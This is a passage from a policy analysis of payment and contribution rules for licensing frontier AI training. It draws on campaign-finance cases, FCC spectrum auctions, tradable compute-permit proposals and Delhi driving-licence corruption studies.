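| New Jersey casinos | Casino industry, including key employees | Banned | Corruption linked to casinos | Upheld, 1989 |
| Louisiana casinos | Companies, key staff, owners of over 10%, spouses | Banned | Local history and prosecutions in nine states | Upheld, 2002 |
| Pennsylvania casinos | Much the same, plus distant investors and out-of-state licensees | Banned | Mostly from two other states | Struck down, 2009 and 2020 |
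| Federal contractors | Anyone negotiating or performing a contract | Banned | Scandals from the 1930s onwards | Upheld for individuals, 2015 |
| Bond dealers | Firms and their municipal finance professionals | $250 allowed | Obvious conflict of interest | Upheld, 1995 |
| Illinois medical cannabis | Growers and dispensaries | Banned | None specific to the industry | Struck down, 2017 |

### How NRSC v. FEC changes the position

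On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *NRSC v. FEC* that Congress can't limit how much a political party spends in coordination with its own candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had been a judge in *Wagner*, wrote for a 6–3 majority, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The government had defended the limits as a way to stop donors from using parties to get round the caps on contributions to candidates. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* quotes the court's finding that the coordination limits were "disproportionate" to that aim.

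The decision leaves the limits on contributions in place, as Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) states explicitly. But the court overruled *Colorado II*, an earlier case that *Wagner* had cited on how to judge the need for a decades-old restriction. The contractor ban has plenty of other support, but a new ban would start with less, and its defenders should expect judges to ask for evidence that each part of it is necessary.

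The ruling also makes parties more useful to donors. An individual could give a national party committee $44,300 in 2026, more than 12 times the limit for a candidate in one election, and the party can now spend without limit in coordination with a candidate. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect joint fundraising committees, in which parties and candidates raise money together, to become more popular. A ban that covered candidates but not parties would therefore be easy to avoid. *Wagner* supports covering parties, because it upheld the contractor ban for gifts to them as well.

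### What a ban leaves open

The biggest gap is independent spending, which is spending not coordinated with a candidate. An executive barred from giving a candidate $3,500 could still give $5 million to a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums because it only spends independently. The D.C. Circuit didn't decide whether the contractor ban can cover gifts to super PACs, since none of the plaintiffs wanted to make one. The Third Circuit also left the question open. A court upheld Louisiana's ban partly because the ban allowed independent spending, so closing this gap might put the whole ban at risk.

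AI companies and investors had good reason to use these routes in the 2026 elections. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation can use super PACs and non-profits. Super PACs must name their donors in public filings, but many politically active non-profits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code don't have to, so the filings can't give a complete total for either side. A ban on developers' contributions would restrict one set of participants in a major political argument, so a judge would be more likely to share Judge Lee's worry about viewpoint.

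Companies can also give through trade groups. In 2022 Louisiana's ethics board allowed the Sports Betting Alliance to contribute even if the state's ban on casino contributions applied to one of its members. An AI trade association could likewise contribute its members' fees unless the law barred it from using applicants' money.

An executive can also raise money from other people. The D.C. Circuit noted with approval that contractors remain free to host fundraisers and ask others to contribute. If an executive persuades 100 colleagues and friends to give $3,500 each, the candidate gets $350,000 and will know who raised it.

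Some gifts please a politician without helping a campaign. Federal law requires a president's inaugural committee to disclose its larger donations but doesn't limit their size. Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom went to a building project, so an ordinary ban on campaign contributions would not have covered it. A gift like this expresses less political support than a contribution to a candidate, so Congress could probably ban it more easily.

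A contribution ban doesn't address the prospect of a future job with a developer. A licensing official who hopes to work for a developer at three times the salary has a strong personal reason to accommodate it, and the developer pays the official nothing until the official has left the government. The cooling-off period that Anderljung and colleagues suggested addresses this problem better.

### A narrow ban for training licence applicants

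Suppose a regulator in the Commerce Department decides on training licences. The president appoints its leaders and can put pressure on them, so the narrowest ban worth having would cover gifts to presidential candidates and national party committees. In plain words, it could provide that:

- The ban applies to the applicant's PAC, its chief executive and directors, anyone who owns more than 10% of it, and the staff who prepare the application or lobby for it.
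- From the day the developer applies until six months after the final decision, none of them may give more than $250 per election to a presidential candidate, or more than $250 a year to a national party committee.
- In the same period, neither the company nor any of these people may give anything to an inaugural committee, or to a public project that the president or a senior official of the regulator has promoted.
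- After a prohibited gift, the regulator stops work on the application for 30 days, whether or not the gift influenced anybody. The delay doesn't apply if the donor gets the money back within two weeks of making the gift.
- Everything else stays legal, including gifts to other candidates, independent spending, volunteering and fundraising.

This draft avoids the main faults of Pennsylvania's law. It covers people who run or control the company or work on the application, and leaves out trust beneficiaries and small investors. The $250 allowance still lets donors make symbolic gifts, which mattered to the dissenters in Louisiana and to the court in *DePaul*. The time limit resembles the one in the contractor ban, and the automatic delay, like Rule G-37, does not require proof of a bargain. As in Louisiana, the ban would affect very few donors, so candidates could still raise enough money to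 campaign.

The delay has to be much shorter than the bond dealers' two years. A dealer barred from working for one city can still work for others, but a developer would have only one regulator to apply to, and a two-year delay could put it out of business. Even a 30-day delay would cost the developer with 100,000 idle chips in the earlier example $144 million. Because that is a heavy penalty for a director's $300 gift, the draft allows time to undo a mistake.

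The restrictions would also last longer than the time limit suggests. If a review takes four months, one application triggers ten months of restrictions, so a developer that applied every January and July would always be restricted. The government could answer that a contractor with continuous work is in the same position, but the argument from *Blount* that the restrictions last a relatively short time would be weaker.

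The draft's main legal weakness is a lack of evidence. Congress can point to a long record of corruption in contracting, but none yet in the licensing of AI training. The closest case is Nvidia's ballroom donation, which concerned chip exports rather than training, and Huang denies that it had anything to do with the H200 decision. Judges would want to know why AI developers pose a greater risk than drug companies or reactor owners, which also need valuable federal permission but face no such ban.

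Congress could respond by applying the same rule to everyone who seeks a federal licence worth more than, say, $100 million. That would answer the complaint that it had singled out AI, but it would restrict many more people and require evidence about more industries. Or Congress could hold hearings first and write the findings into the statute. In those findings, it should compare AI with other licensed industries and explain why existing contribution limits aren't enough, which Pennsylvania never did.

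A court would probably accept the ban on gifts to public projects more readily than the rest, and that ban also addresses the one large gift in the AI field that has already raised suspicion. It should therefore be a separate clause that stays in force if a court strikes down the others. The whole ban should take effect on the day it becomes law. When Illinois passed its contractor ban in 2008, Governor Rod Blagojevich stepped up his efforts to get money from contractors before the ban took effect, which drew the attention of federal prosecutors.

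## Spectrum auctions, where payment decides who gets the licence

Most payment rules in licensing are meant to keep money from influencing who gets a licence. The United States does the opposite with radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts and phone calls. When several qualified applicants want the same frequencies, the highest bidder usually gets the licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has held such auctions since 1994. Before then it gave licences away, but applicants still spent heavily to win them.

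### Hearings, then lotteries

From 1927, federal officials awarded each licence to the applicant they judged would best serve the public interest. Rival applicants presented detailed cases in comparative hearings, and long lawsuits often followed. The winner paid nothing for the licence but accepted obligations to the public. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) cites an estimate that about 80% of the profits of television stations on the VHF band came from holding a scarce licence.

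Applicants competed hard for such valuable licences. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001), a paper by two FCC officials, points out that applicants paid lawyers and engineers to prepare applications, litigate and lobby. This improved an applicant's chances but produced little for anyone else. The hearings were also open to political pressure and charges of bias.

In the early 1980s the FCC had to award more than 1,400 licences for mobile phone networks, two in each of 734 local markets. It asked Congress to allow lotteries or auctions, and Congress allowed only lotteries. Entrants had to show that they could finance and build a network, but "application mills" prepared the paperwork for thousands of newly formed companies. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for the 1,408 licences it awarded by lottery, or about 280 per licence. Hazlett puts the wasted spending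 at $500 million to $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

| Method | Who or what chose the winner | Average time to award |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | Officials judging the public interest | 720 days |
| Lottery | Chance | 412 days |
| Auction | The highest qualified bid | 233 days |

These averages come from the FCC, which had an interest in showing that its auctions worked. According to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, the averages measure the time from application to award.

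Two companies that entered lotteries for rural phone licences in 1988 and 1989 were still waiting in the mid-1990s because the first winners of six licences had withdrawn or been disqualified. After Congress ended most lotteries, the FCC dismissed the applications in 1999 and auctioned the licences in June 2002, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Ranger Cellular and Miller Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003).

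Many winners resold their licences, so companies that wanted to run a network often had to buy from them at the market price. The public received none of that money, and Hazlett estimates that the Treasury lost several times what applicants wasted on the lotteries. Resale corrected some bad assignments, but slowly. Kwerel and Strack note that a company assembling a regional network had to bargain with many owners, any of whom could hold out for a higher price.

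### Coase's argument for a price

In 1951, Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctioning spectrum licences. Dallas Smythe, an FCC chief economist, replied that such ideas were a way for economists to amuse themselves. The economist Ronald Coase found the reply so feeble that it convinced him Herzel was right.

In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), Coase asked why an agency, rather than "the ordinary pricing mechanism", should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi service, an oil company or a broadcaster. An official has no good way to compare uses as different as taxi dispatch and oil exploration, and Coase argued that this variety made a price especially useful. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reprints the passage.

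Suppose a frequency is worth $2 million to a taxi company, $3 million to a broadcaster and $5 million to an oil company. At a hearing, all three would claim that their use was the most important, since there is no penalty for exaggerating. In an auction with rising bids, the taxi company drops out at $2 million and the broadcaster at $3 million, and the oil company wins for slightly more than $3 million. A broadcaster that exaggerated by bidding $4 million would risk having to pay it.

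If each of the three companies had spent $1 million on a hearing, they would have used up $3 million trying to persuade officials. In the auction, about the same sum goes to the Treasury, which can spend it on public services or use it to cut taxes.

The first FCC auction, in July 1994, sold ten national licences for paging and similar services and raised $617 million in 47 rounds of bidding. The Congressional Budget Office noted that the first round produced more than $100 million in bids within minutes, far more than most people had expected. By early 2001 the FCC had held 32 auctions and raised over $32 billion. GAO concluded that auctions were quicker and cheaper than the earlier methods and had little or no negative effect on consumer prices, network construction or competition.

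Congress had refused for decades to allow spectrum auctions. Hazlett attributes this to the influence that free licences gave politicians and regulators over broadcasters, who adjusted their programmes to avoid displeasing them. This is a serious argument against awarding valuable licences at officials' discretion. A ban on fees doesn't stop applicants from spending money to win, and some of it may go on lobbying and political favours that the public never sees. An auction makes the payment public and sends it to the Treasury. Companies can still lobby over the number of licences and their terms, but they have less reason to lobby over who wins.

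### The safeguards in section 309(j)

The highest bidder in an FCC auction gets the licence only if the FCC finds it qualified under the ordinary rules, which cover the public interest and matters such as character, finances and technical ability. Under section 309(j) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, the FCC may hold an auction only when applications are "mutually exclusive", meaning that it can't grant them all. It must also keep trying to avoid such conflicts by other means, including engineering solutions and negotiation.

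Paragraph (7) restricts the FCC from relying on expected auction revenue when it decides what is in the public interest, but only for certain decisions.

| FCC decision | Rule on expected auction revenue |
|---|---|
| What use to assign a band of frequencies to | It may not be a basis for a public interest finding |
| How large an area and how much bandwidth each licence covers | It may not be a basis for a public interest finding |
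| How bidders pay, such as in a lump sum or instalments | It may not be the sole or predominant basis |
| Who may bid | Paragraph (7) sets no limit |
| Whether the winning bidder is qualified | Paragraph (7) does not mention this decision |

In the case about the rural phone licences, Ranger Cellular, one of the two companies that had waited since the 1980s, argued that the FCC had opened the auction to newcomers to raise more money. The D.C. Circuit held that the paragraph restricting the FCC's consideration of revenue didn't apply, so the FCC could consider revenue when deciding who could bid.

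The FCC had said that it was acting to promote competition and bring services to rural areas quickly. A rule about what officials may consider is hard to enforce because they can nearly always give another respectable explanation for a decision.

The lack of a rule on qualifications would be a serious gap in a training licence statute. If an AI regulator auctioned permits, its safety review would be the decision that most needed protection from revenue considerations. Drafters would have to state explicitly that expected revenue must not influence that review, the licence conditions or the number of permits.

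Section 309(j) also sends auction proceeds to the Treasury, apart from some funds that Congress has set aside for particular purposes and the amount the FCC needs to run the auctions. A high bid therefore doesn't give the FCC a bigger budget for other work.

### When training permits would be scarce

Spectrum is scarce because users interfere with each other. Two radio stations broadcasting on the same frequency in the same city can make both unintelligible, so licensing one rules out licensing the other. Safety approval has no such limit. If ten developers can each train a model safely, the regulator can approve all ten, just as the FDA can approve ten safe drugs. Auctioning five licences among them would block five safe projects just to raise money.

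Training permits would become scarce only if the government capped the total computing power for frontier training or the number of runs, since a shortage of reviewers would only delay permits. The government might set a cap to slow the whole field, or because the risks add up even when each run looks acceptable by itself.

Even under a cap, a high bid for an AI training licence would be a weaker sign of public benefit than a high bid for spectrum. Spectrum bidders mostly compete to provide services that customers will pay for, and technical rules limit the interference they cause. An AI developer's bid would reflect its expected profit but not any harm to people who neither buy its product nor bid in the auction. If dangerous capabilities were also the most profitable, the highest bidder might be the developer planning the most dangerous model. An auction could at best choose among projects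 that had already passed a safety review.

### Proposals for tradable AI permits

In the closest published proposal, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) suggests that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits measured in units of computing power. The regulator could auction permits and use the proceeds to pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

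Under Christoph's scheme, the number of permits a developer needs would depend on its safety as well as the size of its training run. Suppose a run would normally need 100 permits at $2 million each. After an independent evaluation, a developer with strong safeguards might need only 80, while one with weak safeguards might need 150. The first would pay $160 million and the second $300 million, which would give developers a strong reason to improve their safeguards.

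It also makes a favourable evaluation worth $140 million, which increases the pressure on the evaluator. A rich developer could also buy the extra 70 permits and keep its weak safeguards. Christoph presents permits as one layer of regulation among several, so a separate pass-or-fail review could close this gap. He also acknowledges that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold, and that carbon markets took years to get right. The European Union at first issued too many carbon permits, and their price crashed.

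Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances to limit the computing power that companies use to run models for customers, rather than train them. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They explain that many carbon markets give allowances away to discourage companies from moving to countries with laxer rules. One method gives each company allowances for a fixed share of its past emissions. If the share is 90%, a company that used to emit 100 units gets 90, and a newcomer gets none. Allocating training permits this way would protect the developers that already dominate the field, while an auction would at least let a newcomer bid.

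Other proposals would slow frontier development without selling anything. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a limit on the models that companies use to automate AI research, and a maximum level of risk. It argues that limits on computing power would treat all frontier companies equally, whereas a government could more easily abuse risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. An auction among applicants that had passed a review would have a similar advantage, though the review itself would leave room for favouritism.

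No published proposal to auction a fixed number of permits for individual training runs appears to exist.

### Three developers and two permits

Suppose the government allows two frontier training runs in a year, and developers A, B and C each want one permit. The regulator first reviews their safety plans and publishes the results. Developers whose plans pass can then bid, and the price rises from a minimum of $50 million until only two bidders are left.

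| | All three pass | A fails the review |
|---|---|---|
| A, which would pay up to $900 million | Gets a permit | Cannot bid |
| B, which would pay up to $600 million | Gets a permit | Gets a permit |
| C, which would pay up to $400 million | Drops out at $400 million | Gets a permit |
| Price of each permit | $400 million | $50 million |
| Government receives | $800 million | $100 million |

If A's security is inadequate, its willingness to pay $900 million makes no difference. B and C get the permits, and A can apply again next year with a better plan. (Under the FCC's rules there wouldn't be an auction at all in this case, because two applicants for two permits don't conflict.)

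But the government loses $700 million when A fails, because nobody is left to push up the price. Reviewing applicants before the auction therefore doesn't remove the financial incentive to approve them. Chip revenue shares create a similar incentive, except that here the money comes from having more bidders. A higher minimum price would reduce the incentive. With a minimum of $300 million, the government would receive $600 million after A's failure and lose only $200 million. Too high a minimum, however, could leave a permit unsold.

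The regulator should also complete all the reviews before it sees any bids, and send the proceeds to the Treasury. If only one developer passes, the regulator should leave the second permit unsold. Anyone who later buys a permit should have to pass their own review, because the seller's good security would not be evidence of the buyer's.

### Whether the richest developers would win

The most obvious objection to auctions is that they favour rich companies. Kwerel and Strack reply that licences go to the bidders that value them most, because investors will back a small company with the best business plan. The FCC told Congress in 1997 that small businesses had won about 53% of the licences auctioned by then, though larger companies tended to hold the licences for more populous areas. GAO found clearer evidence on prices and competition than on small businesses.

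This reply would be weaker for AI. As with priority fees, a university with a valuable but unprofitable project could offer little, and no investor would finance its bid. Large developers would also have a reason to outbid competitors to keep them out. If a permit would earn a start-up $400 million, but the start-up's new model would cost a large developer $500 million in profit, the large developer could outbid the start-up and leave the permit unused. Limiting each developer to one permit per period, as regulators can cap a company's spectrum holdings, would make this harder. The regulator could also reserve a permit for non-commercial research.

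### The pressure to use an expensive permit

In spectrum policy, a licensee's eagerness to use its licence is an advantage. The FCC has argued that the highest bidder will be "highly motivated" to put a licence to valuable use quickly, and section 309(j) requires deadlines to stop companies from hoarding spectrum. The same eagerness could be dangerous with training permits, because a developer that has paid $400 million for one may be reluctant to pause its training run when something looks wrong.

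Economists would answer that the $400 million is spent whether or not the developer continues, so it should consider only future costs and revenues. Kwerel and Strack use this argument to show that auction prices don't reduce later investment in networks. But they concede that a company that overpays can fall into financial distress, especially if it has fixed debts. A developer that borrowed the $400 million at 10% interest would owe $40 million a year in interest, and its lenders would press it to finish the model.

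In an auction of mobile phone licences that ended in May 1996, the FCC let small companies pay in instalments, and some of the winners later declared bankruptcy. Hazlett reports that the FCC relaxed the payment schedules to avert widespread defaults. An AI regulator that accepted instalments would be supervising companies that owed the government money, and stopping an unsafe training run could mean that the debt was never repaid. Developers should therefore pay for a training permit in full before they start.

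The rules could also reduce what a developer loses by stopping. The permit shouldn't expire during a safety pause, and a developer that abandoned a run after discovering a new danger could get back part of the price. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that the government would return with interest if a model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would reward care, but it would also give the developer a reason to hide an incident until it got its deposit back.

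## How payment bans change the behaviour of applicants and officials

If a legislature bans payments for training licences, developers may spend the money on safety, as the legislature hopes, but they may equally spend it on lobbyists or keep it. Their choice depends on what other ways they have to improve their chances of getting a licence, and on how firmly the regulator insists on safety.

### A developer with three ways to improve its chances

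Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to a developer, and its application has a 50% chance of approval. Safety work, a payment or lobbying would each raise that chance to 90%, and adding a second measure would not raise it further. Each measure is therefore worth $40 million before subtracting its cost. If the licence is worth $60 million, each measure is worth $24 million.

| Measure | Cost | Net gain, licence worth $100 million | Net gain, licence worth $60 million |
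|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | $30 million | $10 million | −$6 million |
| Payment | $10 million | $30 million | $14 million |
| Lobbying | $20 million | $20 million | $4 million |

For the $100 million licence, the developer pays if the law allows payment, lobbying and safety work. It lobbies if the law bans only payment, and does the safety work only if the law bans both payment and lobbying.

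Banning only payment makes things worse in this example. The developer's net gain falls by $10 million, the Treasury loses the $10 million it would have received, and the AI model is no safer. Economists call this kind of shift displacement. The ban on export licence fees had a similar result when the government collected its share of chip sales through a tariff instead. Similarly, broadcasters who could not buy a licence spent their money on lawyers and hearings.

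Congress can't ban lobbying entirely, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. But it can make lobbying less effective. If lobbying raised the chance of approval to 75% instead of 90%, its net gain would fall to $5 million and safety work would be the better choice. At 80%, the two options would have the same net gain.

Closing both routes doesn't help when the licence is worth $60 million. Safety work would leave the developer $6 million worse off, so it files the application without it. The standard is at fault, because the regulator approves half of the applications that lack the safety work. If it approved none of those and 90% of the applications that included the work, the developer would expect $54 million from a $30 million investment and would do the work. Developers would no longer apply for a licence worth less than about $33 million, which is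 reasonable if they can't afford to train safely.

A payment ban therefore protects a firm standard from officials who might bend it for money, but it can't replace one. The example also assumes that safety work improves the chance of approval as much as a payment does, and in at least one real licensing office it did not.

### Driving licences in Delhi

In 2004 and 2005 the International Finance Corporation, an arm of the World Bank, followed 822 men who wanted a driving licence in Delhi. *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. Applicants had to get a learner's licence, wait at least 30 days and then pass a road test. The official fees were Rs450, or about $10.

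The researchers randomly divided the men into three groups. They offered the bonus group Rs2,000, over a third of the average monthly pay of those with jobs, for getting the full licence within 31 days of the learner's licence. They offered the lesson group up to 15 free driving lessons straight away. The comparison group received neither offer. Those who got a licence then faced a surprise driving test from an independent school, whose examiners didn't know which group anyone was in.

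| | Comparison | Bonus | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a full licence | 39% | 65% | 48% |
| Hired an agent, among those licensed | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| Failed the surprise test, among those licensed | 61% | 69% | 11% |

A man failed the test if he knew so little about the controls of a car that the examiner wouldn't take him on the road. The difference between 61% and 69% could be chance, but many more men in the bonus group got licences. Out of every 100 men, about 45 in the bonus group got a licence but couldn't drive, compared with about 24 in the comparison group and 5 in the lesson group.

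Applicants who avoided the road test usually did so by hiring an agent. Among licence holders in the comparison group, only 12% of those who hired an agent took the test, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Hiring an agent more than doubled the total cost of a licence, from about Rs560 to Rs1,280, but was still cheaper than learning to drive, which Bertrand and colleagues put at Rs1,800 in fees and time. They estimate that people spent about Rs600 on an agent, a third of the cost of learning, which is the same ratio as in the example above.

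Learning to drive also did little to improve an applicant's chances. Among men who tried to get a licence, the lesson group succeeded only about five percentage points more often than the comparison group, a difference that could be chance. Examiners failed about a third of the men who took the official test without an agent, with nearly the same rate for good and bad drivers. Part of the $100 million example therefore does not hold in Delhi's conditions. If safety work raises the chance of approval by only five points, it brings in $5 million on average and costs $30 million. Ending payments in such an office would not make applicants any safer until the examiners started to reward skill.

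Bribery was already illegal in Delhi, and agents were technically illegal too. The experiment therefore shows how applicants behave under an unenforced ban, and it can't measure the effect of an enforced one. Applicants also chose whether to hire an agent, and those who couldn't drive had more reason to. The researchers lost track of more men in the comparison and lesson groups than in the bonus group, though the bonus group stays ahead even on pessimistic assumptions about the missing men. The published version, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), likewise reports that the bonus group was more likely to pay extra and to get licences without knowing how to drive.

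### Whether payments speed up slow offices

Some economists defend bribes because, like priority fees, they let the people who lose most from waiting go first. Lui (1985) models this mathematically in *An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery*. Each applicant offers a bribe before seeing how long the queue is, and goes ahead of everyone who offered less. Applicants whose time is more valuable offer more, so those with the highest cost of delay go first. For a given number of applicants, this order minimises the average cost of waiting, and the official doesn't need to know what anyone's time is worth.

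The economist Gunnar Myrdal had made the obvious objection, that corrupt officials will slow down to attract more bribes. Lui replies that an official can also lose money by being slow, because some applicants give up and pay nothing. But if he is very fast, hardly anyone needs to pay to jump the queue. The most profitable speed is somewhere in between. In the simplest version of the model it is

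speed of service ÷ rate of arrivals = 1 + 1/*z*,

where *z* is the value of the licence divided by what the most impatient applicant loses in the average time between two arrivals. If *z* is 1, the official does best by working twice as fast as applications arrive. If *z* is 9, he does best at only 1.1 times the rate of arrivals. An official who starts below the most profitable speed has a reason to hurry up, and one who starts above it has a reason to slow down. Lui also shows that if the official can charge everyone an entry fee as well, and sets it to earn as much as possible, working faster always brings in more.

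The formula is less encouraging for a training licence than for a routine permit. A developer would put up with many weeks of delay before it abandoned a valuable training run, so *z* would be high and the formula would predict a slow office. Lui's model also gives the prize to everyone who waits, so it includes no safety test that payments could corrupt. And Lui concedes that an official who can't keep the payments may have no reason to speed up. A lawful priority fee goes to the agency or the Treasury, so officials would need some other incentive for speed, such as the refunds that the immigration service gives when it misses a deadline.

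Banerjee's *A Theory of Misgovernance* (1997) explains why an official might create delay on purpose. His model concerns scarce "slots", such as hospital beds or production licences. The government wants them to go to the people who would benefit most, but some of those people can't afford to pay what a slot is worth to them. The official wants to make money, and the government can't see what he charges or how much red tape (procedures that only waste time) he imposes. He therefore uses both. People who value a slot highly will put up with more red tape, so he can use it to tell them apart from other applicants when he can't do so by price.

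The result depends on a conflict of interest. Banerjee finds that there would be no red tape if the official also cared about giving slots to the right people. Red tape is worst where slots are scarce and where applicants are short of cash or differ widely in how much they have. Frontier developers are seldom short of cash, so this motive for delay would be weak if they were the only applicants, but stronger if universities and start-ups competed with them for a fixed number of permits.

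Some delays come from procedures that produce useful information, such as safety reviews, and *A theory of informative red tape* adapts Banerjee's model to these. Although paying to skip a pointless form harms nobody, an applicant who pays to skip a security test defeats the purpose of the licence.

Surveys of companies support the critics of bribery more than its defenders. Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, used three international surveys, including ones for the World Economic Forum and the World Bank, that asked managers about corruption and the time they spent dealing with officials. Firms that paid more in bribes spent more time with officials, the opposite of what we would expect if bribes bought speed. They also faced a higher cost of capital. Kaufmann and Wei argue that officials who can choose how much trouble to cause may both impose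 more red tape on a firm and demand more bribes from it.

The surveys can't prove that the bribes caused the delay, because a firm with a complicated project may both need more time with officials and be easier to extort. *Deals and Delays*, an article in a World Bank journal, points out that Kaufmann and Wei didn't measure how long firms waited for a service and didn't control for lasting differences between firms.

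The Delhi experiment supports part of each side's argument. The bonus group got their licences 18 days sooner than the comparison group, who took 48 days on average, so people in a hurry could get a licence faster. But examiners who fail good and bad drivers at the same rate are creating an obstacle that an agent can remove. Bertrand and colleagues considered whether the examiners were just lazy, but thought this unlikely because an examiner already sitting in the car can easily tell whether someone can drive. They also estimate that an agent saved an applicant about two hours, worth about Rs80 at average wages, so people are unlikely to have paid Rs600 just to save that time.

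### What a ban does to officials

When a legislature bans a lawful fee, the agency loses revenue. Suppose a regulator has 100 reviewers and pays 30 of them from priority fees. If Congress bans the fees and doesn't replace the money, the other 70 reviewers will need 100 days for a batch of reviews that used to take 70 days. Developers would then have a stronger reason to look for another way to skip the queue. A ban on priority fees should therefore take effect together with funding for those 30 posts.

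A ban also gives the agency less reason to approve doubtful applications or to keep the ordinary queue slow, but it may remove a reason to work quickly too. In Lui's model, an official who finds working faster burdensome and receives no bribes does nothing. Real officials have salaries and supervisors, so the effect would be milder, but a regulator may well be late if delay has no consequences for it. Deadlines are the usual substitute for payment as an incentive, though the studies of drug approvals suggest that officials working against a deadline may make worse decisions. A supervisor who judges reviewers by their speed should also check the quality of their work.

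In Banerjee's model, the government samples some of the people who received slots, checks whether they should have, and fines the official for each mistake beyond the unavoidable number. An AI regulator could similarly have a second team repeat a random sample of its reviews. The sample would have to include refusals as well as approvals, since reviewers who can be blamed only for approving something dangerous will learn to refuse everything.

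*The Pitfalls of a Partially Honest Bureaucracy* models an office that awards permits over time and lets applicants reapply. In the model, when only some officials are honest, the dishonest ones delay and misallocate permits to increase their income from bribes, and a larger share of honest officials doesn't always make the office more efficient. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to apply payment rules to everyone who can hold up an application, including the staff who check that it is complete.

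### Which rules hold when somebody tries to bend them

The most useful evidence on enforcement comes from a second study in Delhi, in which researchers sent six trained actors to 224 agents after the main experiment. Each actor asked for a licence and, except in a control script, mentioned a problem. For actors who mentioned no problem, the agents' final price averaged Rs1,278.

| Problem | Agents who said they could get the licence | Average price if they could |
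|---|---|---|
| Can't drive and has no time to learn | 100% | Rs1,341 |
| No proof of age | 81% | Rs1,607 |
| No proof of address | 50% | Rs2,563 |
| Needs the licence in under 30 days | 8% | Rs1,975 |
| Can't come back to the office | 5% | Rs1,595 |

These are the agents' claims, and the actors didn't go on to get licences. Even so, the only rule that mattered for safety appeared to be the easiest to avoid, at almost no extra cost. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that this is because a supervisor can check a date or a document in the file but can't tell afterwards how well somebody drove. A later review by Banerjee, Hanna and Mullainathan (2012) also treats what an official's superiors can observe as one of the main causes of corruption. Most of the enforcement tools for a training licence are meant to make the safety decision easier to check.

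The 30-day minimum wait held up well, since only 8% of the agents claimed they could shorten it. A rule that the regulator takes applications in order of filing would be just as easy to verify. It wouldn't control how long a reviewer spends on each one, so the regulator should also record when each stage of the review begins and ends. Online systems may help with this. In the India Today article *The Easy Ride*, Datta Majumdar (2025) credits a largely online process with driving middlemen out of licensing in West Bengal, although this is a journalist's judgement rather than a measured result.

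Only seven of the 409 men who got licences in Delhi paid an official directly. A log of payments and meetings between applicants and officials would have missed nearly all the money, which went through agents. A log for training licences would have to cover the developer's lawyers, lobbyists and consultants, and record who was paying them.

Disclosure works best when people harmed by corruption read what the government publishes. Bertrand and colleagues cite a newspaper campaign in Uganda that gave parents the information they needed to monitor local officials, and describe it as highly successful in reducing corruption in schools. A developer's competitors would read the filings on its training licence closely, but they would need to see payments by its affiliates and executives as well as by the company.

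Recusal, which removes an official with a personal interest from a case, is harder to assess because the Delhi study didn't test it. It should work when only one person has the interest, such as a reviewer who owns shares in the applicant. It would have done little in Delhi, where every examiner benefited when colleagues failed applicants and sent them to agents. If a whole agency gains from approvals, a replacement official has the same incentive.

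Written reasons for a licensing decision should name the tests and results behind it in enough detail for another expert to repeat them. Without that detail, a driving examiner who fails people arbitrarily can easily write "poor steering" on the form. In Delhi, an independent surprise retest of the same drivers revealed the problem. Technicians in the Gujarat audit experiment similarly repeated pollution readings.

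**Voiding the licence** is the strongest deterrent on the list, at least in theory. In the example, the developer with the $100 million licence expects $80 million if it makes the secret $10 million payment (a 90% chance of $100 million, minus the payment) and $60 million if it does the safety work. Suppose lobbying isn't an option and the government sometimes discovers the payment.

| Penalty on discovery | Chance of discovery needed to make safety work the better choice |
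|---|---|
| Fine of twice the payment | Over 100%, so never |
| Fine of three times the payment | 67% |
| Loss of the licence | 22% |

The federal bribery statute allows a fine of up to three times the bribe, as well as prison, which executives may fear more than any fine. The threat of losing the licence deters bribery at a much lower rate of discovery than a fine does, because the loss grows with the value of what the developer was trying to buy.

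By the time anyone discovers a banned payment, the developer may have finished the training run, so a penalty that revokes its licence would also have to stop it from using or selling the model. Officials would hesitate to impose this penalty on a company with millions of customers. A statute could make the penalty automatic once a court found that the developer had paid knowingly, and give customers a short period to move to another product.

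### From thousands of drivers to a handful of developers

Favouritism would be much harder to detect from statistics in AI licensing than in driving licences, because an AI regulator might decide only ten applications, while Delhi authorised more than 300,000 driving licences in about a year. If the regulator normally approves half of all applications, a developer would get four approvals in a row by chance one time in 16, which is too weak as evidence to convict a reviewer. But with so few applications, a second team could recheck the main tests in every one instead of relying on a sample.

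The finding that officials bend the rules nobody can check should transfer well to AI licensing, because it depends on what a supervisor can see rather than on the applicant's size. A judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate is at least as hard to verify as a driving test. The percentages from Delhi don't transfer, because they describe young men dealing with minor officials over a few dollars, under a ban that was widely ignored. The firms in Kaufmann and Wei's surveys are a closer comparison, but few were probably as important to their governments as a frontier developer is to the United States.

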